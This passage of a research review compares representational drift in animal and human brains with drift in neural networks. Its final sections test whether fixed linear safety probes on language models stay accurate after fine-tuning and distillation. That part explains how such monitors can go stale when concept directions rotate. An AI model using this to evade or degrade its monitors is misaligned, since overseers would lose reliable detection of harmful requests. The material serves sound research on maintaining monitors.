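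Driscoll and colleagues then trained a decoder for trial type on 20 neurons from one session and tested it on sessions up to 20 days later. Accuracy fell as the interval grew but stayed above chance, and decoders with 30, 50 or 100 neurons were more accurate. The decoder kept working because reversals were rare. Most changes resembled neurons falling silent in the invented example, which weakens a decoder's score, and few resembled the swap, which cancels it. The result for the longest interval is the least certain because only two mice contributed to it.

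For most of the trial, the 20 least stable neurons predicted the trial type better than the 20 most stable ones, even with a decoder trained up to about a week earlier. The stable neurons predicted it well only in the last part of the maze, where the mouse was turning. Restricting a decoder to units that have stayed the same can therefore discard much of the useful information.

Two of the mice learned two new wall patterns, one after the other, while continuing with the old ones, which resembles further training of a model. Activity changed faster within a session when a new pattern was introduced, but the rate of change from day to day stayed about the same. Neurons that had recently responded to the old patterns were disproportionately likely to respond to the new ones. The mice added new associations without greatly disturbing the existing code, though results from only two animals are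 weak evidence.

Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalysed these recordings. Of the neurons strongly tuned to location, 60% changed their tuning within two weeks and 80% within 30 days. They also decoded each mouse's position, speed and heading, a more demanding test than decoding a choice between left and right. On a single day, a linear decoder's estimate of position was off by 47 cm on average, compared with about 1.5 m at chance. The error grew when they applied the decoder to earlier or later days.

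They also fitted a single decoder to data from several days together. It was only slightly worse than separate decoders for each day, and clearly better than a decoder for simulated data that drifted at random by a similar amount. So one fixed decoder could be fairly accurate on all those days, although fitting to a single day did not produce it. Fitting it required recordings from all the days. Someone with only the first day's recordings could not tell which of many equally good decoders would stay accurate.

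### Place cells in the hippocampus

Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, which are active when the animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes* (2013) tracked thousands of cells in the CA1 region of the hippocampus while mice repeatedly explored a familiar environment. A different subset of cells represented the environment each day. The subsets from any two days overlapped by about 15% to 25%, and the cells in the overlap kept the same place fields. These shared cells were enough to represent the mouse's location accurately across weeks.

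In that experiment, cells were active on some days and not others, but their tuning preferences lasted. A 2020 review by Mau, Hasselmo and Cai, *The brain in motion*, describes the result as up to 15–25% of CA1 neurons keeping their firing patterns across weeks. This is a stronger claim than overlap between pairs of days, because the overlapping cells can differ from one pair to the next. If 20% of one day's cells recurred at random on any other day, only 4% would recur on both of two later days.

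Other experiments found that tuning also changes over time. According to *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* (2022), recent long-term recordings show that most CA1 cells change their firing rates or the locations of their place fields within days. By some population measures, hippocampal maps of the same environment at two different times differ as much as maps of two different environments. A minority of cells can keep their tuning for months.

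A place cell's firing rate can also change while its field stays in the same location. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes an experiment by Mankin and colleagues, who recorded place cells in the same box in eight ten-minute sessions over two and a quarter days. Firing rates across the CA1 population grew steadily less similar to those in the first session, and example cells varied in rate but not in field location. Rates in CA3, a neighbouring region, changed less. A measure of response similarity would show drift in this experiment, but a measure of preferred location would show almost none.

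Fixed decoders have given conflicting results in CA1. A 2026 conference poster, *Drift and Stability in Memory-Related Activity of Hippocampal Neurons*, reports that position decoders were highly accurate within a session but failed across days. The share of neurons tuned to place also fluctuated between 30% and 75% from day to day, which means that many of the neurons a decoder relied on may have been uninformative later. Restricting a decoder to the cells active on both days, as in the 2013 result, avoids that problem, but researchers can identify those cells only after the second recording.

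### Smell and vision

In the olfactory system, drift can differ greatly between neighbouring stages of processing. Odours first activate neurons in the olfactory bulb, which sends signals to the piriform cortex. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2023) found over months of imaging that odour responses in the bulb were relatively stable, both in single neurons and across the population. In piriform cortex, by contrast, odour responses drift continually over days. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (2024) cites a finding that smelling an odour every day halves the rate of drift for that odour. Since responses in the bulb are fairly stable, changes in input from the nose are unlikely to explain the drift in piriform cortex.

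In mouse visual cortex, the amount of drift depends on what the animal sees. Researchers mostly find drift in responses to films and natural images, while tuning to simple striped patterns can remain stable for weeks, even in the same experiments. Similarly, a developer who tested a monitor only on simple inputs could miss changes that appear on varied ones.

The human evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels and so averages over many neurons. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, used scans of eight people who each viewed thousands of natural scenes in 30 or more sessions over about a year. For each session, they fitted a model that predicted every voxel's response from the orientations and spatial detail in the image, then tested it on the other sessions.

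The predictions became less accurate as the number of intervening sessions grew (a correlation of −0.17), and the trend was significant in each of the eight people. Roth and Merriam traced the decline to changes in each voxel's average response. It disappeared when they subtracted that average within each session, but remained when they equalised the variance of the responses instead. The voxels had kept their selectivity for images, and slow changes in their baseline caused most of the drift.

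Different voxels shifted in different directions, so the overall response to any single image grew less similar over time. The relations between responses to different images were more stable. Roth and Merriam used their fitted models to simulate responses to 100 images, measured how dissimilar the responses to each pair of images were, and compared the resulting sets of measurements between sessions. These sets were as similar after long gaps as after short ones.

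Baseline shifts make this result less surprising. If a voxel's response rises by the same amount for every image, the difference between its responses to any two images stays the same. A linear decoder's scores would all shift by the same constant, which could make its threshold wrong but would not change the order of the scores. Human visual cortex therefore shows a milder kind of drift than mouse parietal cortex, where neurons lost their selectivity for the task. But functional MRI could miss drift like that in parietal cortex, because gains and losses of selectivity among neurons in the same voxel would partly cancel out.

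### Evidence for stability

Not every area drifts measurably. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* (2024) lists three examples of coding that is considerably stable over many days: orientation tuning in visual cortex, learned movements in motor cortex, and responses to repeated touch in the whisker area, though some individual neurons in the whisker area are highly unstable. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that areas close to sensation or movement may need stable codes, while association areas such as parietal cortex need more flexibility for learning. But responses in piriform cortex and visual responses to films do drift, so this is at best a tendency.

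The evidence on drift is most disputed for motor regions. Many long recordings show stable activity during learned movements, while others show small shifts in tuning, and a study of singing birds found both stable and changing features in one area. Mau and colleagues count motor regions among those that drift and cite reports that activity changed while movements did not, but they also note contrary evidence. These results may differ partly because the studies measured different things, since a population decoder can remain almost as accurate when many neurons' preferred directions shift slightly.

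Population statistics can stay constant even when the responses of single neurons change. In the parietal recordings, the distribution of activity along the maze, the correlations between neurons, and the accuracy of a decoder refitted each day all stayed about the same. If the decoder was more accurate in one mouse than in another at the start, that difference lasted for weeks, even though the decoder came to use different neurons.

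The relations between population responses may persist too. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) cites earlier work in which drift within a region was consistent with an orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation or reflection of the whole activity space. If activity x becomes Qx, where Q is such a transformation, then

Qx · Qy = x · y

for any two responses x and y, so all lengths and angles are unchanged. A 2026 poster by Sylte, *Representational Drift in Hippocampal CA1 Is Geometrically Preserved*, reports a similar finding for place cells.

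Readout misalignment can also occur when the geometry of the responses is stable. If the responses change from x to Qx, where Q is orthogonal, the score of a fixed decoder with weight vector w changes from w · x to w · Qx, which can be completely different. The weights Qw would reproduce the old scores exactly, because Qw · Qx = w · x, but they would have to be estimated.

### Changes in behaviour

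An animal that performs equally well every day may still run faster, be calmer or look elsewhere on some days, and neurons that respond to speed, arousal or gaze will change their activity even if the neural code is fixed. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (2022) examined this in recordings from many areas of the mouse brain. Changes in running and arousal raise or lower activity across large parts of the brain at once, which reduces response similarity without any change in tuning. The study found about as much drift in CA1 as elsewhere during natural images, although CA1 neurons did not reliably represent the images. Response similarity can therefore fall even in areas that don't represent the stimulus.

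Driscoll and colleagues tested whether changes in behaviour could explain the drift in parietal cortex. For each neuron and each day, they fitted a model that predicted activity from the mouse's running, its position in the maze, the trial type and rewards. If only behaviour had changed, a neuron's model from one day should still have worked on another, because it would receive the new behaviour as input. But its predictions worsened with time and eventually did no better than a model that ignored all these variables. After about 20 days, a neuron that the model had described well was more likely to have lost or changed its relationship to behaviour than to have kept it, and only about 7% of neurons were consistent over gaps of 10 to 20 days. The difference in neural activity between trials with very similar behaviour and trials with very different behaviour was also small compared with the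 change over time.

That model did not include where the mouse was looking. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the eyes of fourteen adults as they looked freely at photographs for five seconds each, in six sessions spread over an average of three weeks. For the photographs shown in every session, Yuan and colleagues mapped each person's gaze and measured how far the viewing time would have to move across the image to turn one session's map into another's. This distance grew with the time between sessions. People also spread their gaze less widely over an image as they saw it more often.

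To test whether this could produce drift, they darkened the parts of each photograph that the person had looked at less and passed the result through CORnet-S, an image-recognition network modelled on the primate visual system. In all four layers tested, the network's activations for the same photograph differed more when more sessions separated the gaze maps, even though its weights were fixed. Similarly, when checkpoints are compared on different text, the effects of the text can be mistaken for changes in the model.

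The experiment shows that changes in gaze are large enough to produce a drift-like trend. It does not show how much of the drift in recorded brains comes from gaze, because Yuan and colleagues recorded no neural activity and did not compare the size of the network's changes with real data. Darkening is also a crude substitute for an eye movement, which shifts the entire image on the retina. The objection that gaze causes apparent drift applies most strongly to free viewing of films and natural images, where visual drift is most common. Changes in gaze could also explain why tuning to striped patterns is more stable, since looking at a different part of a uniform pattern changes the retinal image little.

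### Changes in the recording

Calcium imaging adds the problem of recognising the same cell each day from its position and shape. A wrong match looks like a change of tuning, and a missed match can look like a neuron dropping out. In *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics*, a three-week study of CA1, researchers could re-identify just over 50% of cells after two weeks, and a larger share over shorter intervals. Matching errors that accumulate with time would produce the same gradual decline that researchers take for drift, as happens with long lineages of dictionary features.

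Driscoll and colleagues matched cells by location and neighbours, checked every match by eye on all days, and excluded days on which they were unsure of a cell. They also found small but statistically significant changes between the first and second halves of a single session, which errors in matching cells across days cannot explain. *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* (2025) found no change in the number of cells detected in six mice imaged over hundreds of sessions, so gradual signal loss is unlikely to explain the results. In the human scans, models transferred between adjacent sessions about equally well throughout the year, which is also evidence against a decline in measurement quality.

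### What remains under tighter control

Virtual reality keeps the visual surroundings constant more reliably than a physical maze, where smells and lighting can vary. CA1 responses still drift when mice return to familiar virtual environments, but this control cannot rule out every other cause. An experiment that directly changes the amount of drift gives stronger evidence about what causes it.

In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited granule cells, which lie upstream of CA1, while mice repeatedly visited such environments. Drift in CA1 fell markedly. Errors in matching cells or small differences in the display would have affected the recordings with or without the inhibition, so they cannot easily explain the reduction. The inhibition was designed not to change what the animals sensed or did, though an unnoticed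 effect on attention is hard to rule out.

GoodSmith and colleagues also found that drift was concentrated around transitions between episodes and did not build up evenly during an experience. Khatib, Ratzon and colleagues (2023) reached a related conclusion in *Active experience, not time, determines within-day representational drift in dorsal CA1*. If drift depends on experience rather than time, recordings a week apart could show very different amounts of drift depending on what the animal did in between, and rates per day from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

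The evidence for drift within the brain is therefore strongest in CA1 and parietal cortex, where individual neurons change their relationship to a familiar task more than measured behaviour or recording error seems to explain. The evidence is weaker for visual responses to natural images, because few studies have tracked gaze closely enough. Roth and Merriam consider a gradual fall in arousal over months of scanning a possible cause of the baseline shifts in human visual cortex.

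Even drift that passes these tests may not disturb the parts of the brain that use the signal. Haimerl and Machens simulated a network of 2,592 neurons that represented an input of 169 numbers. They kept every connection fixed and changed only how easily each neuron fired, by a small random amount each day. When one neuron became less active, it inhibited its neighbours less, and they took over part of its role. The simulation reproduced all four kinds of drift. Neurons dropped in and out at about the rate seen in parietal cortex, tuning preferences moved, response similarity fell as it does in olfactory cortex, and decoders fitted on one simulated day did poorly on others, but the network's own fixed readout reconstructed the input as accurately as before.

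## Causes of drift and how a readout can survive it

Haimerl and Machens produced drift without changing any connection between neurons. Most other explanations assume that learning never stops. Even after an animal or artificial network has mastered a task, each new experience changes its connections a little. If many settings of the connections work equally well, nothing pulls them back to the original one.

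### Noisy learning among equally good solutions

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analysed a network simple enough to solve mathematically. An input x passes through a weight matrix U to a hidden layer h, and then through a matrix W to the output:

h = Ux,  ŷ = Wh = WUx

For any rotation Q, replacing U with QU and W with WQ⁻¹ changes the hidden activity from h to Qh but leaves the output the same, because the two changes cancel. The network therefore has a continuous family of equally good solutions whose hidden layers are rotated copies of each other.

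Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using randomly drawn examples, so individual updates vary even when their average is zero. If an update raises the loss, later ones correct it. Movement along the family of solutions doesn't raise the loss, so it accumulates into a random walk that slowly rotates the hidden layer. For random inputs with n dimensions, the rate of this walk is

D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

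where η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Halving the learning rate makes drift per training step eight times slower. Frequent inputs also drift more slowly. For a large network in which one input makes up half of all examples, the equations give that input about 46% of the drift rate of the others. This agrees with the slower drift for familiar odours in piriform cortex.

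Inputs that are irrelevant to the task can drive the same process, as Pashakhanloo (2025) showed in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*. One of the networks studied there learns to represent the input directions with the most variance and to ignore the rest. Once it has done so, an input with a relevant part x∥ and an irrelevant part x⊥ changes the weights by

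ΔW = η W x∥ x⊥ᵀ

An input causes drift only when it has both a relevant and an irrelevant part. The drift rate grows with the number of ignored dimensions and with their variance. If the relevant directions all have variance 1, raising the variance of the ignored dimensions from 0.2 to 0.4 makes drift about five times faster.

Learning new things could also overwrite old representations. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) describes a proposal by Devalle and colleagues that storing new memories keeps altering the synapses that store old ones, so activity patterns gradually become less alike. If so, more learning should cause more drift. In Driscoll and colleagues' experiment, representations in the two mice that learned new wall patterns did not drift faster from day to day, which is weak evidence against the proposal.

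### A bias towards sparser solutions

Equally good solutions can differ in how much a small change in the weights would raise the loss. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, argue that noisy learning slowly moves a network towards solutions where such changes raise it less. Suppose the good solutions lie along the floor of a valley in the loss that widens at one end. Noise pushes the weights up the sides, and the slope that brings them back also points slightly towards the wide end, so repeated corrections move the weights there. This is implicit regularization, a preference among solutions that comes from the training process and not from any term in the loss.

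Ratzon and colleagues trained a network to predict what an agent would see next as it moved along a corridor. The loss fell quickly and then stayed level. As training continued for much longer, the number of active hidden units slowly fell, while the remaining ones became more informative about position. After this directed drift, the share of active units levelled off, but their tuning kept changing. Nearly all of 1,151 simulations with different tasks and learning rules showed fast learning followed by slow directed drift. Gradient descent without noise produced no change after the initial learning.

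Recordings from CA1 in four laboratories showed a similar trend, with fewer active or place-tuned cells over time and more spatial information per cell. Most drift experiments begin after long training, so they may miss this phase.

Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025) reach a similar result in *Stability through plasticity* by counting solutions. Any input below a neuron's threshold leaves it silent, whereas a particular intermediate level of activity requires one particular input. Many more weight settings therefore produce silent neurons, so a random walk through the weights spends most of its time in those settings. Silent neurons don't react to small disturbances, which protects old memories but makes new ones harder to learn. The preference for silent neurons depends on the model's weight limits.

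Excitability changes of the kind Haimerl and Machens simulated leave the connections fixed, so a neuron's preferred stimulus can shift only so far, and the shifts should cluster around zero. In a version of their model with noisy synaptic learning, the shifts eventually spread evenly over all possible values. Haimerl and Machens point out that recordings from macaque motor cortex show the clustered pattern. But a random walk that has not had time to spread would look similar, so separating the two explanations takes long recordings.

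### Which noise best matches mouse visual cortex

*The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (Aitken, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) compared drift in mice with drift in artificial networks under several kinds of noise. In one of the two mouse datasets, 73 mice watched a 30-second film ten times in each of three sessions. The researchers divided the film into one-second blocks and defined drift as the difference between the mean responses to the same block in two sessions.

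This difference was slightly larger than the mean response, and its direction was far from random. About half of its length lay in the few directions in which responses already varied most between repeats. Drift also tended to reduce activity along those directions, so the most active neurons became less active and others became more active. Mice performing an image-detection task showed the same pattern.

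Aitken and colleagues then trained convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, on small photographs and continued training after accuracy had levelled off. The randomness of SGD alone produced very little drift. They tried five additional kinds of noise in the layer before the output:

- adding random numbers to the units' inputs
- multiplying the units' activity by random numbers
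- adding random numbers to the gradients
- switching off random weights (weight dropout)
- switching off random units (node dropout)

All five caused drift while accuracy stayed stable, but node dropout matched the mouse data best. Switching off mainly the most variable units matched the data about as well, while switching off the least variable units caused little drift.

The amount of noise was tuned to fit the mouse data, so the evidence for node dropout comes from the pattern of drift, not its size. The match doesn't show that cortical neurons switch off in this way. Aitken and colleagues suggest that widespread but uneven inhibition could have a similar effect.

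### A test in a language model

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, looked for drift in OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing code, over two trillion tokens of pretraining at a constant learning rate. For each of 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop, Wilam found the 5% of feedforward neurons that responded to it most. The sets found with two versions of the test prompts overlapped by 84% at the same checkpoint, which gave a measure of noise.

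For 16 constructs, Python's rules constrain the next token at certain positions, and the model's loss at those positions had mostly stopped falling after 4% of training. But the set of neurons associated with a construct never settled for any of the 169 constructs. Late in training, about 30% of a set still changed over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, beyond what noise would produce. At the end of training, removing a construct's current neurons raised the loss by 0.40 more than removing random ones. Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing the set from the 4% mark from that of removing random neurons. Linear probes still identified the constructs with a median accuracy above 99% at all three trained checkpoints tested, so the information stayed available to a linear readout, though not necessarily to the same readout at each checkpoint.

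These results fit only part of the theory. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's analysis predicts that frequent constructs drift more slowly, but they didn't at any checkpoint. Wilam estimated frequency from other Python code because OpenCoder's training data is not public. A free random walk should also keep a steady pace at a constant learning rate, but the turnover kept slowing. In the one layer measured, the weights covered 65% of the distance expected of a free walk early in training and 30% late.

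Neurons that left a set returned in 57% of cases, while similar neurons that had not just left joined it in 17%. Wilam concludes that training probably moves the model among equivalent implementations within a region that gradually narrows, though why it narrows is unknown. The evidence comes from one training run and concerns individual neurons. A feature's direction in the residual stream could stay the same while the neurons that write to it change.

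### How a readout can stay accurate

As with a linear probe, drift at right angles to a readout's weights leaves its score unchanged. In the earlier four-neuron example, with the readout A + B − C − D, neuron A can gain 2 units of activity and B can lose 2 without changing the score. With hundreds of neurons and one readout, nearly all directions are of this kind.

Chance alone can protect a readout from much of the drift, because a random direction in a layer with many units is usually almost perpendicular to the readout's weights. In Aitken and colleagues' networks with node dropout, the output weights turned by only 2.6° over five passes through the training data, even though the layer feeding into them drifted a lot. That drift was almost perpendicular to the output weights, but no more so than a random direction would be in a layer with 84 units. With gradient noise instead of dropout,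 the output weights turned by 18.6°.

Redundancy helps when drift does affect a readout. If neurons B and D swap preferences in the four-neuron example, A + B − C − D gives zero on every trial, but A − C still separates left from right. Readouts from mouse visual cortex show similar tolerance. Aitken and colleagues fitted classifiers in different sessions to tell the first second of the film from the last. The classifiers pointed 57° apart on average, yet each worked nearly as well on another session as on its own. Classifiers rotated by the same angle in random directions did only slightly worse, so the tolerance came mostly from having many dimensions. A readout for a harder task than telling two scenes apart would probably tolerate less drift.

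A readout can also change along with the activity. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* simulates a network that keeps learning with a little noise. Its hidden layer drifts, but its output weights continually realign, and its error stays small. In a second simulation, where the output weights are frozen and the hidden weights drift with no learning signal, performance falls substantially.

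### How much adjustment parietal cortex would need

Rule and colleagues measured how much each kind of protection could help in the parietal recordings. For each place in the maze, they compared the direction in which mean activity changed between consecutive sessions with the directions in which activity changed as the mouse moved along the maze, which a readout of position depends on. They also compared it with the directions of trial-to-trial variation at the same place, which they call noise. Their index is 0 for chance alignment and 1 if the drift lies exactly along the strongest direction in the set being compared.

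Drift scored 0.36 for the noise directions and 0.15 for the coding directions (range 0.11 to 0.24 across mice). For random drift, 95% of scores fell below about 0.07. Most drift therefore resembled ordinary variation between trials, but more of it affected the coding directions than chance would explain. The index shows that drift was not limited to directions that a readout of position ignores, although it can't be converted into a percentage of the drift.

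Choosing the most stable neurons would not have solved the problem. Of the quarter of neurons with the most stable tuning, at most 8% were also in the top quarter for signal quality on every day.

To find out how much a readout would have to change, Rule and colleagues fitted a decoder M_d for each session d while penalising differences between sessions:

(1 − λ) Σ_d ‖x_d − M_dᵀz_d‖² + λ Σ_d ‖M_{d+1} − M_d‖²

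Here x_d is the variable to decode, such as position, and z_d is the neural activity. When λ is zero, each session gets its own best decoder, and as λ approaches 1, all sessions share a single decoder. Letting the weights change by about 12% to 25% per session was enough to match the performance of the separate decoders.

That calculation uses all the sessions at once, which a brain could not do. Rule and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that updates the weights after each sample, in proportion to the latest error:

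w ← w + η(x − w · z)z

This decoder kept up with the drift by changing its weights by about 10% a day. In the example shown, its average position error was 47 cm, within 3% of the error of a single decoder fitted to all the days. Combining cells from several mice into one population of 1,238 reduced the required change to below 4% a day. Simulated random drift would have required 93%. The real drift was more predictable, and in three of four mice, limiting simulated drift to between 14 and 26 dimensions, about a fifth of the total, matched the performance of a shared decoder.

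The updating rule needs the mouse's true position at every moment to calculate the error. Rule and colleagues suggest that the brain gets comparable feedback from the outside world and from mismatches between brain areas, but they did not observe such signals. Haimerl and Machens's model needs no feedback because its readout never has to change.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface uses a decoder outside the brain, for example to let a person with paralysis move a cursor by imagining a hand movement. Unlike the brain's own readouts, this decoder stays the same until someone recalibrates it.

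In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 73 sessions over five years from one user with electrodes in motor cortex. Two decoders fitted within the same session already pointed 41° apart. After one to two weeks the angle was 71°, and the share of variance in the intended movement that a decoder explained (R²) fell from 0.39 to 0.21. Changes in average activity also pushed the cursor steadily to one side, often strongly enough to make control almost impossible.

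A shift in neurons' average activity and a change in their preferred directions need different repairs. In one example, an old decoder had an R² of −0.21, and correcting for the new average activity raised it to 0.23. In another, the preferred directions had changed, and the same correction left R² at about zero, while a newly fitted decoder reached 0.53. The first case resembles a monitor that needs only a new threshold, and the second resembles one that needs new weights. These figures overstate drift in the brain itself, because part of the change comes from electrodes moving and wearing out.

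Standard recalibration requires the user to stop and make a set of movements towards known targets. Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2023), in *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*, avoid this by translating new recordings into the form of the old ones, so that the original decoder still works. Their best method, Cycle-GAN, trains one network to make the new recordings look like those from the first day and another to tell the translated recordings from the real ones. A reverse translation must also recover the original recordings, which limits the possible mappings. Training these networks doesn't require knowing what movement the animal intended.

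The tests covered six monkeys and five tasks, with recordings spanning up to about 100 days. On the day after the original fit, the method's R² was 0.02 below that of a decoder retrained daily. A simpler method, which rotates a few main patterns of activity into alignment, was 0.11 below. The gap grew with time for all the methods.

Wilson and colleagues instead retrain the decoder on guesses about what the user wanted. If the cursor moves steadily towards one corner, the user's target is probably there, even if the path is noisy. Their statistical model infers the likely target at each moment, with a confidence level, and the decoder learns most from the confident guesses. The user kept control of the cursor for a month without supervised recalibration.

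On pairs of days, this approach performed about as well as methods that match the statistics of the recordings, and all of them failed when the days were too far apart. When Wilson and colleagues recalibrated repeatedly from one simulated session to the next, inferred targets continued to work, while a statistical alignment method accumulated errors until it failed. One likely reason is that two sets of recordings can have matching statistics even if the same pattern now corresponds to a different movement, and matching the statistics does not correct that mistake.

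### How far the comparison with language models holds

Like the brain's own readouts, a language model's later layers can adapt to drift. Training updates them together with the earlier layers, so when a concept's direction rotates, the weights that read it can rotate too. An outside monitor, like the decoder of a brain-computer interface, receives no such updates, and the training loss doesn't penalise a change that harms only the monitor.

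The later layers may still give the monitor some protection. In the simulation with frozen output weights, nothing constrained the hidden layer once learning stopped. But in a fine-tuned model, later layers have to use the activations, and light fine-tuning may barely change those layers, so a direction they rely on can't move far without affecting the output. A monitor that reads such a direction should be safer from drift than a probe for a property the model never uses.

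The theories of drift also assume that the task stays the same and that performance has levelled off, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) estimates concept directions from the difference between average activations on positive and negative examples. Across fine-tuned checkpoints, changes in these directions correlated strongly with changes in behaviour. The representations of refusal and power-seeking changed significantly, while that of stereotypes stayed comparatively stable. Neuroscientists would not call this representational drift, because the behaviour changed too.

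Fine-tuning can also move many models in the same direction. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changed four model families along directions for seven traits, including harmlessness and power-seeking. One combination of traits accounted for much more of the variation between runs than would be expected from random changes of the same size.

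High dimensionality protects a probe less when drift aligns with the probe's weights than when drift is random. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a random change typically shifts the probe's score by about 1/64, or 1.6%, of the maximum shift possible for a change of that size. If the change has a cosine of 0.3 with the probe's weights, the shift is 30% of that maximum. A monitor for harmful requests is especially exposed if fine-tuning changes the model's harmlessness.

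Other differences make a monitor easier to maintain. A deployed model's weights stay fixed until the next update, so the monitor doesn't need continuous adjustment, although users may start to send different inputs. Researchers can record every unit without error and keep the old checkpoint for comparison.

They can also run the same text through both versions, which gives exact pairs of old and new activations. Neuroscientists rarely have such pairs. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, aligned recordings from two people over 1,106 and 871 days using canonical correlation analysis, the technique behind the SVCCA scores for language models. Ma and colleagues explain that this method requires trials of the same behaviour with matching start and end points, which everyday movement seldom provides. Any text works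 for a language model, so realigning a monitor after an update is much easier.

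## Fixed probes on a changed model

A monitor needs realigning only if an update has damaged it, and an update can rotate a concept's direction without damaging the monitor. A linear probe keeps working as long as positive examples still score above negative ones, which depends on the angle of the rotation, how far apart the two groups were before the update, and how activations vary within each group.

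### How much accuracy a rotation costs

Suppose that a probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves with the same spread σ. Signal detection theory measures their separation with d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages divided by σ. Pick one request at random from each group. The difference between their scores is d′σ on average, and its spread is √2 σ because the variances of the two scores add up. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

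AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

In the simplest model of a rotation, the activations for each group form a round cloud with spread σ in every direction. Let δ be the vector from the centre of the harmless cloud to the centre of the harmful one. A probe with weights of length one, at an angle θ to δ, gives the two centres scores that are ‖δ‖ cos θ apart, and its scores have spread σ at any angle. The original probe points along δ, so its d′ is ‖δ‖/σ. If fine-tuning turns δ by θ and leaves its length and the clouds' spread alone, then

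d′ after = d′ before × cos θ

A rotation of 30° therefore keeps 87% of the separation. A d′ of 2 drops to 1.73, and a d′ of 4 drops to 3.46. The table gives the AUC for these and other cases.

| Rotation | Separation kept | AUC, starting from 0.921 (d′ = 2) | AUC, starting from 0.998 (d′ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | 96% | 0.912 | 0.997 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.890 | 0.993 |
| 35° | 82% | 0.877 | 0.990 |
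| 60° | 50% | 0.760 | 0.921 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At 30°, the weaker monitor loses about 0.03 in AUC and the stronger one about 0.005. The stronger monitor loses less because its two groups barely overlap even after moving closer together. However, its errors grow by a larger factor. The share of pairs in the wrong order roughly triples for the stronger monitor, from 0.23% to 0.72%, and rises from 7.9% to 11.0% for the weaker one.

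### Eight successors of four base models

Tsatsos tested this on four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has two successors, the original developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model.

The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Each probe was a logistic regression on one layer's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Each was tested on a type of prompt missing from its training set. The safety direction is the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones. The rotation is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's.

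| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC of base probe on base | AUC of base probe on successor | AUC of successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
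| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a second test set that none of the probes had trained on, it ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. OR-Bench has 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones.

These results do not rule out a small loss. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval on XSTest extends to −0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap. Four model families are also too few to show how often monitors go stale, which is the subject of Duan's larger benchmark.

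Comparing the probe with its earlier score also understates the performance lost by reusing it. Unsafe and safe prompts were easier to separate in the successor models, so a newly trained probe beat the old one in all eight cases on XSTest, by 0.006 to 0.033. On OR-Bench, the old probe scored about 0.06 below a new one on the Llama and Qwen2.5-14B chat models, even though it scored higher on both than on their predecessors.

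### Why the angle predicts so little

Distillation rotated directions unrelated to safety about as much as it rotated the safety direction. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", whether it was longer than the median, and which half of the prompt types it belonged to. The direction for prompt length rotated further than the safety direction in every family. Sampling error does not explain the angles, because correcting for noise changed the cosines by at most 0.03.

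For the distilled models, the cosine formula predicts that the old probe will keep 82% to 86% of the separation available to a new one. It kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, which leaves the probe's scores unchanged.

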